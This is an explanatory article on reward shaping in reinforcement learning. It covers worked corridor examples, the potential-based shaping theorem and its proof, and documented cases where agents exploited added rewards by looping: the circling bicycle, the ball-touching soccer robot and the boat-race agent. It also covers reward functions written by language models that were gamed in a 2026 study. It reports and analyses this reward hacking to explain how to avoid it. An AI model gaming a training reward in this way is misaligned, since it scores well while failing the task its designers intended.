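# Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning and When It Preserves Optimal Policies

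## What reward shaping is

Reward shaping is the practice of adding extra rewards to a reinforcement learning task to help an agent learn it faster. Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. The reward that defines a task often comes too rarely for the agent to learn from it quickly, so a designer who knows something about the task can add rewards for steps in the right direction. Wiewiora (2017), in *Reward Shaping*, gives the example of chess, where the objective is to win the match and a single match takes many moves. The extra rewards are used only during training. The agent is ultimately judged on the task's own reward, and badly chosen extra rewards can teach it to do something else.

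### The decision problem

The usual mathematical setting is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It consists of a set of states S, a set of actions A, a transition rule T(s′ | s, a) that gives the probability of landing in state s′ after taking action a in state s, a reward function R(s, a, s′) that assigns a number to each transition, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. "Markov" means that the transition probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on how the agent got there. R is called the task reward because it defines the task.

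A policy, written π, is a rule that says which action to take in each state, or with what probability to take each one. An agent that follows a policy collects a sequence of rewards r₀, r₁, r₂ and so on, and its return is their discounted sum:

return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Murphy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning*, describes two purposes of the discount factor γ. It keeps the sum of rewards finite when the interaction never ends, provided that γ is below 1 and the rewards are bounded, and it makes early rewards worth more than late ones. With γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 at the start if it arrives after 15 steps and 0.84 if it arrives after 17. In many tasks, the episode ends at a terminal state. No reward follows that state, and the agent begins again from a starting state.

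The value Vπ(s) is the expected return of an agent that starts in state s and follows policy π. The action value Qπ(s, a) is the expected return of an agent that starts in s, takes action a regardless of π, and follows π from then on. A policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher value from any state. Several policies can be optimal, but they all share the same values, V∗ and Q∗, and every finite MDP has at least one deterministic optimal policy.

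The optimal values satisfy a recursive condition, the Bellman equation:

V∗(s) = max over a of E[R(s, a, s′) + γV∗(s′)]

E is the average over the possible next states s′. The value of a state is the largest expected sum of the next reward and the discounted value of the next state that any action can give. The expression inside the maximum is Q∗(s, a), so an agent that knows Q∗ can act optimally by choosing the action with the highest Q∗ value in each state. It doesn't need to look further ahead, because Q∗ already includes the discounted future rewards.

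### A corridor with one reward

An agent can move left or right in a corridor of three cells, numbered 0, 1 and 2, with a goal G beyond cell 2. Moving left from cell 0 leaves it in cell 0. Entering G gives a reward of 10 and ends the episode. Every other move gives a reward of 0, and the discount factor γ is 0.9.

We find the optimal values by working backwards from G. Moving right from cell 2 enters G and gives a reward of 10, so V∗(2) = 10. Moving right from cell 1 gives no reward and leads to cell 2, whose value is discounted by 0.9, so V∗(1) = 0.9 × 10 = 9. Similarly, V∗(0) = 0.9 × 9 = 8.1. The same method gives the action values for a wrong first move. For example, moving left from cell 2 leads to cell 1, so the value of that action is 0.9 × 9 = 8.1.

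| Cell | V∗ | Q∗ for right | Q∗ for left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.1 | 8.1 | 7.29 |
| 1 | 9 | 9 | 7.29 |
| 2 | 10 | 10 | 8.1 |

Right has the higher entry in every row, so the only optimal policy is to go right everywhere. A policy that chooses left or right with equal probability at every move has a value of about 4.29 from cell 0, 5.24 from cell 1 and 7.36 from cell 2, and a policy that always goes left has a value of 0.

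How well the action values guide the agent depends on the discount factor. Murphy computes them for a very similar row of three cells. With γ = 0, only the final step into the goal has any value, so the agent has no basis for choosing between earlier actions. With γ = 1, every action in every cell has the same value, because the agent can always turn round and reach the goal later for the same return. In the corridor, all six action values would then be 10, and the agent would have no reason to prefer right to left.

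### Why the task reward may not be enough

Working backwards from G requires a map of the corridor. A learning agent has no map and must estimate the values from its own moves. Q-learning, one of the standard methods, keeps a table with an estimate Q(s, a) for each state and action, and after every move it shifts one entry toward what the agent has just experienced:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + η[r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

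The maximum is over the actions a′ available in the next state, and η is the learning rate, which sets the size of the shift. Suppose that every value in the table starts at 0 and that η = 1. Until the agent first reaches G, each update combines a reward of 0 with a next value of 0, so the table does not change. When the agent first reaches G, the value of "right" in cell 2 becomes 10 and no other value changes. If the agent then walks straight from cell 0 to G on its second and third runs, the second run raises the value of "right" in cell 1 to 9, and the third raises its value in cell 0 to 8.1.

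Before the first success, the agent can only wander. In the corridor this does little harm, because an agent that moves by coin toss needs 12 moves on average to get from cell 0 to G. With a hundred cells in front of G instead of three, the average is 10,100, and a corridor is an easy case, with two actions and no dead ends. This difficulty is usually called sparse reward, which Murphy defines as a reward of 0 for almost all states and actions. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, gives the example of robot manipulation, where a success may register only after the robot has reached for an object, grasped it and put it down in the right place.

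Even after an agent finds a reward, it has to work out which of its earlier decisions deserve credit. Laud (2004), in *Theory and Application of Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, illustrates this with backgammon. If a win gives a reward of 1 and everything else gives 0, many moves separate a decision from any evidence about it, and the number of possible positions in between can grow exponentially with the delay. Chance makes the problem harder because a good move is sometimes followed by a loss, so the agent must see the same situation many times before the average result is informative.

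### Training on one reward, judging by another

Reward shaping adds a shaping reward F to the reward function of the original process M = ⟨S, A, T, R, γ⟩, which gives M′ = ⟨S, A, T, R + F, γ⟩. The states, actions, transition probabilities and discount factor stay the same. In the simplest case, F is a fixed function of the same transition (s, a, s′) that determines R. The agent trains on M′, but the designer evaluates the resulting policy on M. If the designer also counted F in the evaluation, the result would be a different task.

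Suppose the designer adds an extra reward of 1 for every move to the right. An agent that walks straight from cell 0 to G now collects 1, then 1, then 11, so its discounted return in training is 1 + 0.9 + 8.91 = 10.81. Its score on the task is still 8.1. The remaining 2.71 came from F and does not count toward the score, although it may have helped the agent find its way to G.

Laud observes that any conventional reinforcement-learning algorithm can run on M′, because M′ is itself an ordinary MDP. Much of the appeal of shaping is therefore that the designer doesn't have to change the learning algorithm. The danger is that the algorithm receives only the sum R + F after each move, so it cannot distinguish the task reward from the added reward. In 1998 Randløv and Alstrøm reported that a simulated cyclist, given extra reward for progress toward a goal, had learned to ride in circles. In *Policy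 Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) identified a form of F, the discounted difference of a potential between two states, that leaves the optimal policies unchanged.

F encodes prior knowledge. Laud compares an agent with a person looking for a room in an unfamiliar building. The person already knows what elevators do, where stairwells tend to be and how room numbers relate to floors, while the agent typically gets little more than its coordinates. Laud drew on a 1996 survey by Kaelbling, Littman and Moore, who concluded that learning without prior knowledge does not scale to large problems and that designers would have to build in some bias. Shaping supplies that bias through the reward, which every reinforcement-learning algorithm already uses. The knowledge can also come from the agent's own experience. For example, a program can use that experience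 to compute a bonus for visiting unfamiliar states, which is a shaping reward when the designer adds it to R.

### From animal training to robots

The term "shaping" comes from the psychology of conditioning. In a Skinner box, an animal learns to press a lever for food. Laud explains that it learns faster if the experimenter feeds it for approaching the lever instead of waiting for it to press the lever by accident. The experimenter rewards progress toward the target behaviour as well as the behaviour itself. Bahrpeyma traces the computational version to B. F. Skinner's 1938 work, by way of research on physical robots in the 1990s.

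In *Robot Shaping*, Dorigo and Colombetti (1994) used the term more loosely than the definition above. By "shaping" a robot, they meant the whole course of training it by reinforcement to perform a target behaviour chosen in advance. They connected simulated and real robots to a learning classifier system, a program that learns a population of condition-and-action rules. The best results came when both the agent's architecture and the training strategy matched the structure of the behaviour, and they reported that results from simulation carried over smoothly to the real robots.

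Mataric (1994), in *Reward Functions for Accelerated Learning*, came closer to the modern idea. She trained several robots on a foraging task and, in Laud's account, enriched their rewards by reinforcing more than one goal and by using progress estimators, functions that give positive or negative feedback depending on whether the robot is getting nearer to a goal. A robot far from finishing its task could then still learn from its last few moves. Neither robot study supplied a general test for when such additions are harmless. That test came later, with a formulation that separates R from F so that one can compare the best policies with and without F.

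### What shaping is not

Designers can change what an agent learns from in ways other than shaping, and theorems about shaping do not automatically apply to those methods. Bahrpeyma sorts the methods by what they do to the task reward, R. This classification is his own proposal rather than standard vocabulary, but it usefully distinguishes shaping as keeping R in the learning signal and adding something to it.

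A designer may instead replace R. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of outputs, a reward model learns to predict their preferences, and the agent trains on the model's scores. In the corridor, this would mean deleting the 10 at G and training on a model's score for each move. Asking whether this preserves the optimal policies makes sense only if some explicit construction relates the model's scores to an original reward.

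Redistribution changes when the agent receives the task's reward, without adding any new reward. An agent that reached G in three moves could receive 10/3 for each move instead of 10 at the end, and the undiscounted total would still be 10. Some methods for training language models similarly spread a single score for a finished text over its tokens, the small pieces of text that make it up.

Relabelling changes an episode's goal after the episode ends. Suppose an episode stops with the agent in cell 1, without having reached G. An agent whose policy takes the goal as an input can still learn from the episode if it is relabelled as a successful attempt to reach cell 1. The reward changes because the goal has changed, so relabelling, unlike redistribution, does not generally preserve the episode's original total reward.

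A curriculum changes the order of the tasks but not the reward. The agent might start in cell 2 until it reliably enters G, then in cell 1, then in cell 0. This addresses the same problem as shaping, and an animal trainer might call it shaping too, but the agent still receives only the reward R. Bahrpeyma groups it with methods that change how actions are chosen or how the learning update works, but not the reward.

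### The two questions

Whether a proposed F changes which policies are optimal and whether it makes learning faster are separate questions. Setting F to 0 everywhere preserves every optimal policy but does not speed up learning, while an F that gives large rewards can lead an agent very quickly to the wrong behaviour. Laud complained in 2004 that Ng and colleagues had shown faster learning in experiments but had left largely unanalysed which shaping rewards speed learning up and which delay it. In Bahrpeyma's assessment, the first question has established answers for particular constructions of F, while theory on the second remains more limited and more closely tied to individual methods.

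## How an added reward can change the best behaviour

A bonus of 1 for each move to the right does not change the best policy in the corridor, which is to go right everywhere. A bonus of 3 does. Moving right from cell 2 now gives 10 for the goal and 3 for the move, so finishing is worth 13. The agent can also step left to cell 1, which gives nothing, step right again for a bonus of 3, and go on like this for ever. Starting from cell 2, the bonuses come on the second, fourth and sixth moves and so on, and their discounted sum is

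0.9 × 3 + 0.9³ × 3 + 0.9⁵ × 3 + … = 2.7 / (1 − 0.81) = 14.21

Moving back and forth between cells 1 and 2 therefore earns more shaped reward than entering G. The optimal policy for the shaped task is to go right in cells 0 and 1 and left in cell 2. It differs from the original optimal policy only in cell 2, but an agent that follows it never enters G, so its score on the original task from cell 0 is 0 instead of 8.1.

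### How large a bonus the corridor can take

Let b be the bonus for a move to the right. From cell 2, finishing is worth 10 + b and shuttling is worth 0.9b / 0.19, or about 4.74b. Finishing is better as long as

10 + b > 4.74b, which means b < 10 / 3.74 ≈ 2.68

The same kind of comparison in cells 0 and 1 gives no lower threshold, so a bonus below about 2.68 does not change the best behaviour anywhere in the corridor. Adding more cells does not change the threshold, because the bonus needed to make turning back worthwhile is smallest in the last cell before the goal.

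The threshold depends on the discount factor. With γ = 0.99 instead of 0.9, it falls to about 0.21, because the later bonuses in the loop lose less of their value. With γ below about 0.62, no bonus is large enough to make shuttling better than finishing. Raising γ so that the agent takes account of a distant goal therefore also makes a badly chosen bonus more dangerous.

Without discounting, a loop that gains even a small reward each round will, if repeated enough times, outweigh any reward for finishing. Toryn Klassen's 2016 presentation of the paper by Ng and colleagues gives an undiscounted example with a row of states, where every move has a reward of −1, reaching the goal gives 100, and each move toward the goal adds a bonus of 3. A step back and a step forward give −2 for the moves and 3 for the bonus, so each round trip gains 1.

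Both examples go wrong because the agent is rewarded for making progress but not penalized for losing it. Suppose that each move left in the three-cell corridor carries a penalty of 3. The detour from cell 2 then begins with a loss of 3, and the discounted bonus for coming back is only 2.7, so finishing is best again. In the lecture slides *Shaping*, Parr (2024) avoids such loops in undiscounted tasks by requiring the shaping rewards around any closed loop of states to add up to 0.

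### The cyclist and the soccer player

The best-known loop comes from a bicycle simulation. In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) tried to train an agent to keep a bicycle upright and ride it to a goal a kilometre from the start. They used Sarsa(λ), a relative of Q-learning that updates its values from the actions the agent actually takes. In their first experiments, they rewarded the agent for driving toward the goal but "did not punish it for driving away from it" (quoted in Klassen's presentation of Ng and colleagues). The agent rode in circles around the starting point, at a radius of 20 to 50 metres.

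A simplified calculation shows why riding in circles could earn a large bonus. Suppose that the bonus is proportional to the distance gained towards the goal, and that there is no penalty for moving away. During half of each lap, the rider gets closer to the goal by up to 40 metres on the smallest circle and 100 metres on the largest. Ignoring discounting and the reward at the goal, 10 to 25 laps would earn as much as riding the whole kilometre. A bicycle is also very stable when it circles at a certain radius.

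The other standard example is a soccer robot. In Parr's version, the designer wants the robot to score goals and adds a reward for getting the ball. The robot then "vibrates" against the ball, touching it continually without ever trying to score. If γ is 0.99, touching the ball at every step forever is worth 100 times the reward for one touch. If a goal ends the episode, scoring is then the better choice only if a touch is worth less than about a hundredth of a goal.

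The soccer story is harder to trace than the bicycle story because Parr does not name a team or cite an experiment. Darwin United, an entry in the 1998 RoboCup simulator competition, used rewards of this kind. *Evolving Team Darwin United* (Andre and Teller, 1999) describes rewarding players for getting near the ball and for kicking it, but does not report a vibrating player. Without a first-hand account, the story is better treated as an illustration than as an experimental result.

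Andre and Teller's scoring rule would in any case have made vibrating a poor strategy. They bred the players by genetic programming, which selects and recombines programs according to a fitness score, and they computed that score once per game. They ranked winning above goals, goals above kicking the ball, and kicking above getting near it, and each item outweighed all the lesser ones combined. In the longer version of the paper, they started each player halfway along the kicking scale and limited the whole scale to a hundredth of a point. A goal was worth a full point, while a player that kicked the ball all game could gain at most 0.005 points, because the kicking reward was capped instead of accumulating with every touch.

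Ng and colleagues traced some well-known "bugs" in shaping to rewards that are not potential-based. Loops can also arise from other bonuses, such as a novelty bonus that keeps an agent watching television static, and even from the task reward. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes a boat-racing game in which the agent circled through three targets for points instead of finishing the race. The task reward R was itself misspecified, so preserving its optimal policies would not have corrected the behaviour.

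### A bonus for staying alive

A bonus can do harm even if it is the same for every action. Suppose each move in the corridor gives an extra reward of c until the episode ends. Finishing from cell 2 is worth 10 + c, while wandering forever is worth c + 0.9c + 0.81c + … = 10c. Finishing is better only if c is below about 1.11.

In the corridor, entering G stops the bonus, so an agent that delays finishing collects more of it. In a discounted task that never ended, the same bonus would add 10c to the value of every policy and leave their ranking unchanged.

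Parr's hypothetical bicycle example works this way. The designer rewards the agent for balancing, and turning toward the goal risks a fall. Suppose that balancing in circles forever is worth 100, reaching the goal 105 and a fall 0. If the turn causes a fall one time in ten, attempting it is worth 0.9 × 105 = 94.5, so circling is optimal. This cyclist would look much like Randløv and Alstrøm's, but punishing it for riding away from the goal would not remove the reward for balancing.

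### A bonus that makes another goal better

A reward that the agent can collect only once may still be too large. Suppose the corridor has a second exit to the left of cell 0, with a charging point that ends the episode and is worth nothing in the task. The designer adds a bonus of 9 for reaching it.

From cell 0, the charger gives 9 immediately, while the goal is worth 8.1, so the best action is now to go left. From cell 1, the charger is worth 0.9 × 9 = 8.1 and the goal is worth 9, so going right is still best. The bonus changes the optimal action only in cell 0, so a designer who starts every test in cell 2 would see the agent reach G every time. A bonus above about 12.35 would make going left best from all three cells.

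The agent gains no extra reward by looping here, and it does not delay the end of the episode. Giving a bonus only once therefore stops the agent from collecting it repeatedly, but the designer still has to compare the bonus's size with the value of the task reward.

### A wrong optimum or a stuck learner

An agent can shuttle between cells 1 and 2 even when the bonus is small enough, so this behaviour does not by itself show that the bonus is too large.

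Suppose the bonus is 2, which is below the threshold, and a Q-learning agent starts in cell 1 with a learning rate of 1 and every table entry at 0. It always chooses the action with the highest entry and breaks ties at random. By chance it goes right and then left. The entry for "right" in cell 1 is now 2 and the entry for "left" in cell 2 is 1.8. The entry for "right" in cell 2, which it has not tried, is still 0. The agent will therefore repeat the same two moves forever, as their entries rise toward 10.53 and 9.47, and never learn that finishing from cell 2 is worth 12.

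Forcing the agent to move right once from cell 2, after its values have settled, separates the two cases:

- With a bonus of 2, the entry for "right" becomes 12, which is above 9.47, so the agent finishes from then on.
- With a bonus of 3, the entry becomes 13, which is below 14.21, so the agent returns to shuttling.

More exploration solves the problem in the first case. In the second, it only makes the agent find the wrong optimum more reliably, so the designer has to change the reward. Both agents fit the usual description of reward hacking because they settle on behaviour that scores well on the training reward but badly on the task.

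Researchers had tested rewards learned from user data by training a policy on them. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2021) points out that a bad policy can come from a bad reward or from a failure to optimise a good one.

A designer who already has an optimal policy for the original task, perhaps because the test problem is small, can compare that policy's return on R + F with the return of the policy the agent learned. If the learned policy scores higher, the original policy is no longer optimal under R + F, while a lower score means the agent hasn't found an optimal policy for R + F.

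Randløv and Alstrøm observed that their reward function rewarded circling, but their bicycle report does not include enough information to tell whether circling earned more reward than riding to the goal. A rider that had never found the goal, a kilometre away, could have circled in either case.

### Rewards written by language models

Designers can now ask a language model to write the shaping reward, and the same mistakes appear. In *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026) had Claude Haiku 4.5 write a reward function in Python from a description of each task. They then trained agents with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard algorithm that improves a policy in small steps. They used four simulated robot tasks and nine grid worlds, in which an agent may have to find a key, open a door and reach a goal.

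In the simplest condition, the model wrote one function and the agent trained on it. In the iterative condition, the researchers ran a trial of 500 episodes in the grid worlds, then gave the model the results and a diagnosis and asked it to revise the function, up to three times. They also trained some agents without shaping and others with rewards written by people. The table gives average success rates over ten runs in four of the grid worlds, measured in the last 100 of 3,000 training episodes.

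| Task | No shaping | One attempt by the model | Revised by the model | Written by people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey-8×8 | 2.3% | 58.3% | 97.6% | 100.0% |
| KeyCorridor | 11.7% | 31.2% | 86.7% | 29.2% |
| LavaGap | 64.4% | 38.2% | 54.4% | 63.1% |
| FourRooms | 27.2% | 19.9% | 23.3% | 17.7% |

Shaping helped a lot where the agent otherwise almost never succeeded. But in LavaGap and FourRooms, agents without shaping did best on average, even better than those trained on rewards written by people.

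Wang and colleagues found two recurring faults in the model's first reward functions. In one, which they called "reward flooding", small rewards at every step outweighed the reward for finishing. One function for DoorKey-8×8 gave 0.02 for each forward step, so the agent walked in circles to collect it and solved the task only about 5% of the time. Another function gave 0.01 for each step the agent held the key. The other fault was errors about the environment, such as mixing up action numbers, which led to rewards for the wrong behaviour. Less often, the bonuses were too small to guide the agent.

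The results suggest that the failures in DoorKey-8×8 came mostly from the reward functions rather than from bad luck in training. When the researchers trained on one fixed function with ten random seeds, success rates had a standard deviation of 0.3 percentage points. With ten different functions and a fixed seed, it was 47.5 points. This does not show that every bad function made the wrong policy optimal, because a function can leave the optimal policy unchanged and still consistently keep PPO from learning it.

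In Hopper, where a one-legged robot learns to move forward, training time appeared to limit performance. Agents without added reward averaged a return of 453 after 1,000 episodes and 882 after 1,600. Agents trained with the original revision procedure for the same total of 1,600 episodes averaged 525.

The automatic diagnosis could not reliably separate these cases either. It flagged possible reward hacking when the average shaped reward was above 0.5 and the success rate was below 20%, which Wang and colleagues describe as a heuristic rather than proof. In a test with only three runs, removing this check raised success in KeyCorridor from 71% to 100%. The check failed more clearly in Hopper and another locomotion task, which have no yes-or-no measure of success, so the program always recorded a success rate of 0. It reported reward hacking after every trial and led the model to delete useful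 parts of the reward.

Much of the benefit seems to have come from telling the model which mistakes to avoid. When the researchers supplied only the scores and asked for a better function, the success rate fell to 68.6% in DoorKey-8×8 and 11.5% in KeyCorridor. Adding a fixed list of common mistakes, without diagnosing the particular function, brought it back to 87.6% and 70.7%.

They then included such guidance and a full description of the interface in the first prompt and tested Haiku 4.5, Claude Opus 5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro on both tasks. Opus 5 reached 91.1% and 84.2% on its first attempt and 99.9% on both tasks after revision. But across the three models and two tasks, none of the six differences between first attempts and revisions remained statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The researchers did not require the generated rewards to be potential-based,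 so even the successful ones were not guaranteed to preserve the optimal policy.

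## The potential-based form: why it is safe, and in what sense nothing else is

A shaping reward is potential-based if it equals the discounted change in a number attached to each state. The designer chooses a function Φ, the potential, that rates how promising each state is, and pays the agent

F(s, a, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

for a move from s to s′. An agent that moves to a much better state gains the difference, and it loses the difference again if it goes back. The action a has no influence on the payment, which depends only on where the agent was and where it landed.

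In 1999 Ng and colleagues proved that adding such an F to any task leaves its optimal policies unchanged, and that any other F changes them in at least one task. A set of online notes from 2025, titled *Reward Shaping*, credits Porteus with a result similar to the first of these results, which he published in 1975 as the "transformation method".

### The theorem and its conditions

As before, M is the original task and M′ is the shaped one. The theorem assumes that there are finitely many states and actions. If γ is below 1, Φ can be any function that assigns a real number to each state. It doesn't have to be accurate, or even sensible. If γ is 1, the theorem needs two more assumptions to keep the sums finite: there is an absorbing state, which the agent can never leave and where it earns nothing more, and every policy reaches that state with probability 1. The theorem then has two directions:

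- **Sufficiency:** if F is potential-based, a policy is optimal in M′ exactly when it is optimal in M.
- **Necessity:** if F is not potential-based, there are transition probabilities T and a task reward R for which no optimal policy of M′ is optimal in M.

The theorem also assumes that the potential stays fixed during training, and Bahrpeyma (2026) still states the guarantee with that assumption. According to the notes *Reward Shaping*, Devlin and Kudenko extended the result in 2012 to potentials that change over time.

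### The corridor with a potential

Suppose the designer gives cells 0, 1 and 2 of the corridor the potentials 0, 3 and 6. The goal G has potential 0, as the theorem requires of a state that ends the episode. With γ = 0.9, the rewards for the six possible moves are as follows.

| Move | F | R + F |
|---|---|---|
| 0 → 1 | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| 0 → 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 → 2 | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| 1 → 0 | −3 | −3 |
| 2 → G | −6 | 4 |
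| 2 → 1 | −3.3 | −3.3 |

An agent that moves back and forth between cells 1 and 2, starting from cell 1, collects 2.4 and then −3.3. One round trip is worth 2.4 − 0.9 × 3.3 = −0.57, and repeating it forever is worth −0.57 / (1 − 0.81) = −3. Under the flat bonus of 3 for each move to the right, the same behaviour earned 15.79.

Entering the goal carries a shaping penalty of 6, but an agent that walks straight from cell 1 to G still earns 2.4 + 0.9 × 4 = 6, compared with 9 in the original task. The difference of 3 is the potential of the starting cell. Every other policy here loses the same amount: the return falls from 0 to −3 for shuttling and for going left forever, and from 5.24 to 2.24 for choosing each move by coin toss.

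### Adding up the payments along a path

The loss is the same for every policy because the payments cancel. An agent that passes through the states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on collects the shaping rewards

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The term γΦ(s₁) in the first bracket cancels with −γΦ(s₁) from the second, and the same happens at every later state. Such a sum is called telescoping. After n moves, only the two ends are left:

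γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀)

If γ is below 1 and Φ is bounded, the first term shrinks to 0 as n grows. If the episode ends in a state with potential 0, the term is also 0. Either way, the discounted shaping rewards add up to −Φ(s₀), whatever route the agent takes. The policy doesn't affect the starting state, so F changes the return of every policy from that state by the same amount, and the optimal policies remain optimal.

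Individual loops can still yield positive shaping reward. A natural potential for the corridor is minus the number of moves to the goal, which gives −3, −2 and −1. A round trip from cell 1 to cell 2 and back then yields 1.1 − 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.38, and an agent that repeats it forever earns a discounted total of 2 in shaping reward. However, an agent that walks straight to the goal earns the same 2, along with the task reward. Parr's rule that loops should yield zero shaping reward is therefore exact only when γ is 1. With discounting, the requirement is that all complete paths from a state yield the same discounted total.

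Φ is always bounded when there are finitely many states, but with infinitely many it can be unbounded, and shaping can then change the optimal policy. Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave (2022), in *Calculus on MDPs*, use the example of an agent that starts at 0 on the number line and walks outwards forever, either to the right or to the left. If F gives 1 for every step to the right and 0 for every step to the left, it has the form γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), with Φ(n) = (γ⁻ⁿ − 1) / (1 − γ) on the right and 0 on the left. But Φ grows as fast as the discounting shrinks it, so when γ is 0.9, γⁿΦ(sₙ) approaches 10 on the right instead of 0. Going right then earns 10 more in discounted shaping reward than going left, enough to overturn a task reward that favours left by 5.

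The discount factor in F is just as important. According to Parr, practitioners sometimes omit it and use Φ(s′) − Φ(s). This adds (1 − γ)Φ(s′) to the correct shaping reward on every move, so the agent gets a small extra reward for being in a promising state. Suppose the designer gives the cells potentials of 0, 7 and 14, which overestimates cell 2. From cell 2, the return from finishing is 10 − 14 = −4 with or without the discount factor in F. The return from shuttling is −14 with it and −7 + 0.9 × 7 − 0.81 × 7 + … = −3.68 without it, so omitting the discount factor makes shuttling better than finishing.

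### The same result from the Bellman equation

The telescoping sum compares whole paths. Ng and colleagues proved sufficiency through the Bellman equation instead, which shows what happens to each action in each state. The optimal action values of the original task satisfy

Q∗(s, a) = E[R(s, a, s′) + γ max Q∗(s′, a′)]

where the maximum is over the next action a′. Subtract Φ(s) from both sides, then add γΦ(s′) inside the expectation and take it away again:

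Q∗(s, a) − Φ(s) = E[R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ max (Q∗(s′, a′) − Φ(s′))]

The last Φ(s′) can go inside the maximum because it is the same for every action a′. The terms γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) are the shaping reward F. If we write Q̂ for Q∗ − Φ, the equation becomes

Q̂(s, a) = E[R(s, a, s′) + F(s, a, s′) + γ max Q̂(s′, a′)]

This is the Bellman equation of the shaped task. It has only one solution, so Q̂ must be the optimal action values of that task. In each state, shaping has subtracted the same number from the value of every action, so the action that was best before is still best.

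The argument also works for a policy π that is not optimal. We replace the maximum with an average over the actions that π takes, and obtain for every policy

Q′(s, a) = Q(s, a) − Φ(s) and V′(s) = V(s) − Φ(s)

where the primes mark the values in the shaped task. The notes *Reward Shaping* reach the same identity for tasks with a fixed number of steps by working backwards. It holds at the last step by construction, and if it holds at one step, it also holds at the step before.

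In cell 2 of the corridor, the optimal action values for right and left were 10 and 8.1. A potential of 6 in that cell subtracts 6 from both, leaving 4 and 2.1, so the gap between them is still 1.9. More generally, potential-based shaping does not change the advantage, Q(s, a) − V(s), for any policy. The advantage measures how much better or worse an action is than the policy's usual behaviour.

The identity also holds for suboptimal policies, which is useful because few learning algorithms find an exactly optimal one. It implies that V′∗ − V′π = V∗ − Vπ, so a policy that falls short of the optimum by some amount in the shaped task falls short by the same amount in the original task. For example, the value of the coin-tossing policy from cell 1 is 3.76 below the optimum in both tasks.

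Shaping does not preserve the ratios between policies' returns, though. The coin-tossing policy earns 58% of the optimal return in the original task and 37% in the shaped one. Stopping training when the agent reaches 95% of the optimal shaped return is therefore different from stopping at 95% of the optimal return in the original task.

### The ideal potential

Since V′∗ = V∗ − Φ, a designer who sets Φ equal to V∗ gets a shaped task in which every state has an optimal value of 0. In the corridor, this means potentials of 8.1, 9 and 10:

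| Cell | Pay for right | Pay for left |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −0.81 |
| 1 | 0 | −1.71 |
| 2 | 0 | −1.9 |

Every optimal move has a shaped reward of 0, and every other move has a negative one. For example, moving left from cell 2 gives 0.9 × 9 − 10 = −1.9. These rewards are the advantages of the moves under the optimal policy, so the agent learns the full long-term loss from a mistake as soon as it makes one. If the outcome of an action depends on chance, the shaped reward for a single move can be higher or lower than the advantage, but the average is still 0 for optimal actions and negative for the rest.

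An agent in this shaped task can act optimally by looking only at the next reward. Parr describes the effect on value iteration, which applies the Bellman equation to every state repeatedly until the values stop changing. The values usually all start at 0. In the original corridor, value iteration needs three sweeps to carry the reward back from G to cell 0, but with the ideal potential, the starting values of 0 are already correct.

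V∗ is the ideal potential, but anyone who knows it has already solved the task. Ng and colleagues therefore suggested approximating it, and in grid worlds they used an estimate based on the distance to the goal. The approximation can be rough. Even with potentials of 0, 3 and 6, which are well below the optimal values, moving right gives a higher reward than moving left in every cell, so an agent that looks one move ahead would still reach G.

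### Why any other form fails somewhere

The necessity proof starts with the states, the actions, the discount factor and F already fixed. If F is not potential-based, the proof then constructs an environment and a task reward for which F misleads the agent.

Suppose first that F depends on the action, so that two actions can both lead from s to s′ but F is Δ higher for one than for the other. If the task reward is Δ/2 higher for the action with the lower F, that action is better by Δ/2 in the original task but worse by Δ/2 in the shaped task. A safe F must therefore depend only on the two states.

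Now choose a state z and make it absorbing. To keep the calculation short, suppose that F pays nothing once the agent is there. An agent in state x can reach z directly, or it can go through another state y. The two routes collect

F(x, z) and F(x, y) + γF(y, z)

Let Δ be the second total minus the first. If Δ were 0 for every x and y, we could define Φ(s) = −F(s, z) and rearrange the equation to get F(x, y) = γΦ(y) − Φ(x), so F would be potential-based. So if F is not potential-based, Δ is nonzero for some x and y.

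The difference shows up in a small environment where one action in x leads to z, the other leads to y, and every action in y leads to z. The task reward is Δ/2 for going directly from x to z and 0 for everything else. If Δ is positive, the direct route is better in the task by Δ/2. Shaping adds Δ more to the detour through y than to the direct route, so the detour is better in the shaped task by Δ/2. If Δ is negative, the detour is better in the task and the direct route is better in the shaped task. A complete proof must also handle moves from a state to itself and shaping rewards given in the absorbing state, but the idea is the same.

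A bonus of 2 for each move to the right was harmless in the corridor, but a small change to the environment can make it alter the optimal policy. Suppose a new passage leads from cell 1 straight to G, and using it counts as one move to the right. Without the bonus, the passage is worth 10 and walking through cell 2 is worth 9. With the bonus, the passage is worth 12 and walking is worth 2 + 0.9 × 12 = 12.8, so the agent takes the longer route because it contains two bonuses. Any bonus above 1.11 has this effect. With the potentials 0, 3 and 6 instead, the passage is worth 10 − 3 = 7 and walking is worth 6, so the original difference of 1 remains.

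### What the converse leaves open

The converse still allows other shaping rewards to be harmless in some tasks. In the original corridor, any bonus of less than about 2.68 for moving right leaves the best behaviour unchanged. Ng and colleagues made this exception in their abstract, saying that other transformations may mislead "unless further assumptions are made about the underlying MDP".

The bonus is safe only because the designer knows a lot about the task. If the goal were worth 5 instead of 10, the threshold would fall to about 1.34, and a bonus of 2 would make the agent shuttle. Even a safe bonus gives a weaker guarantee than a potential does. With a bonus of 2.5, going to the goal from cell 1 is worth 13.75 and shuttling forever is worth 13.16. The optimal policy is still correct, but an agent can get within 5% of the best possible shaped return without ever reaching the goal.

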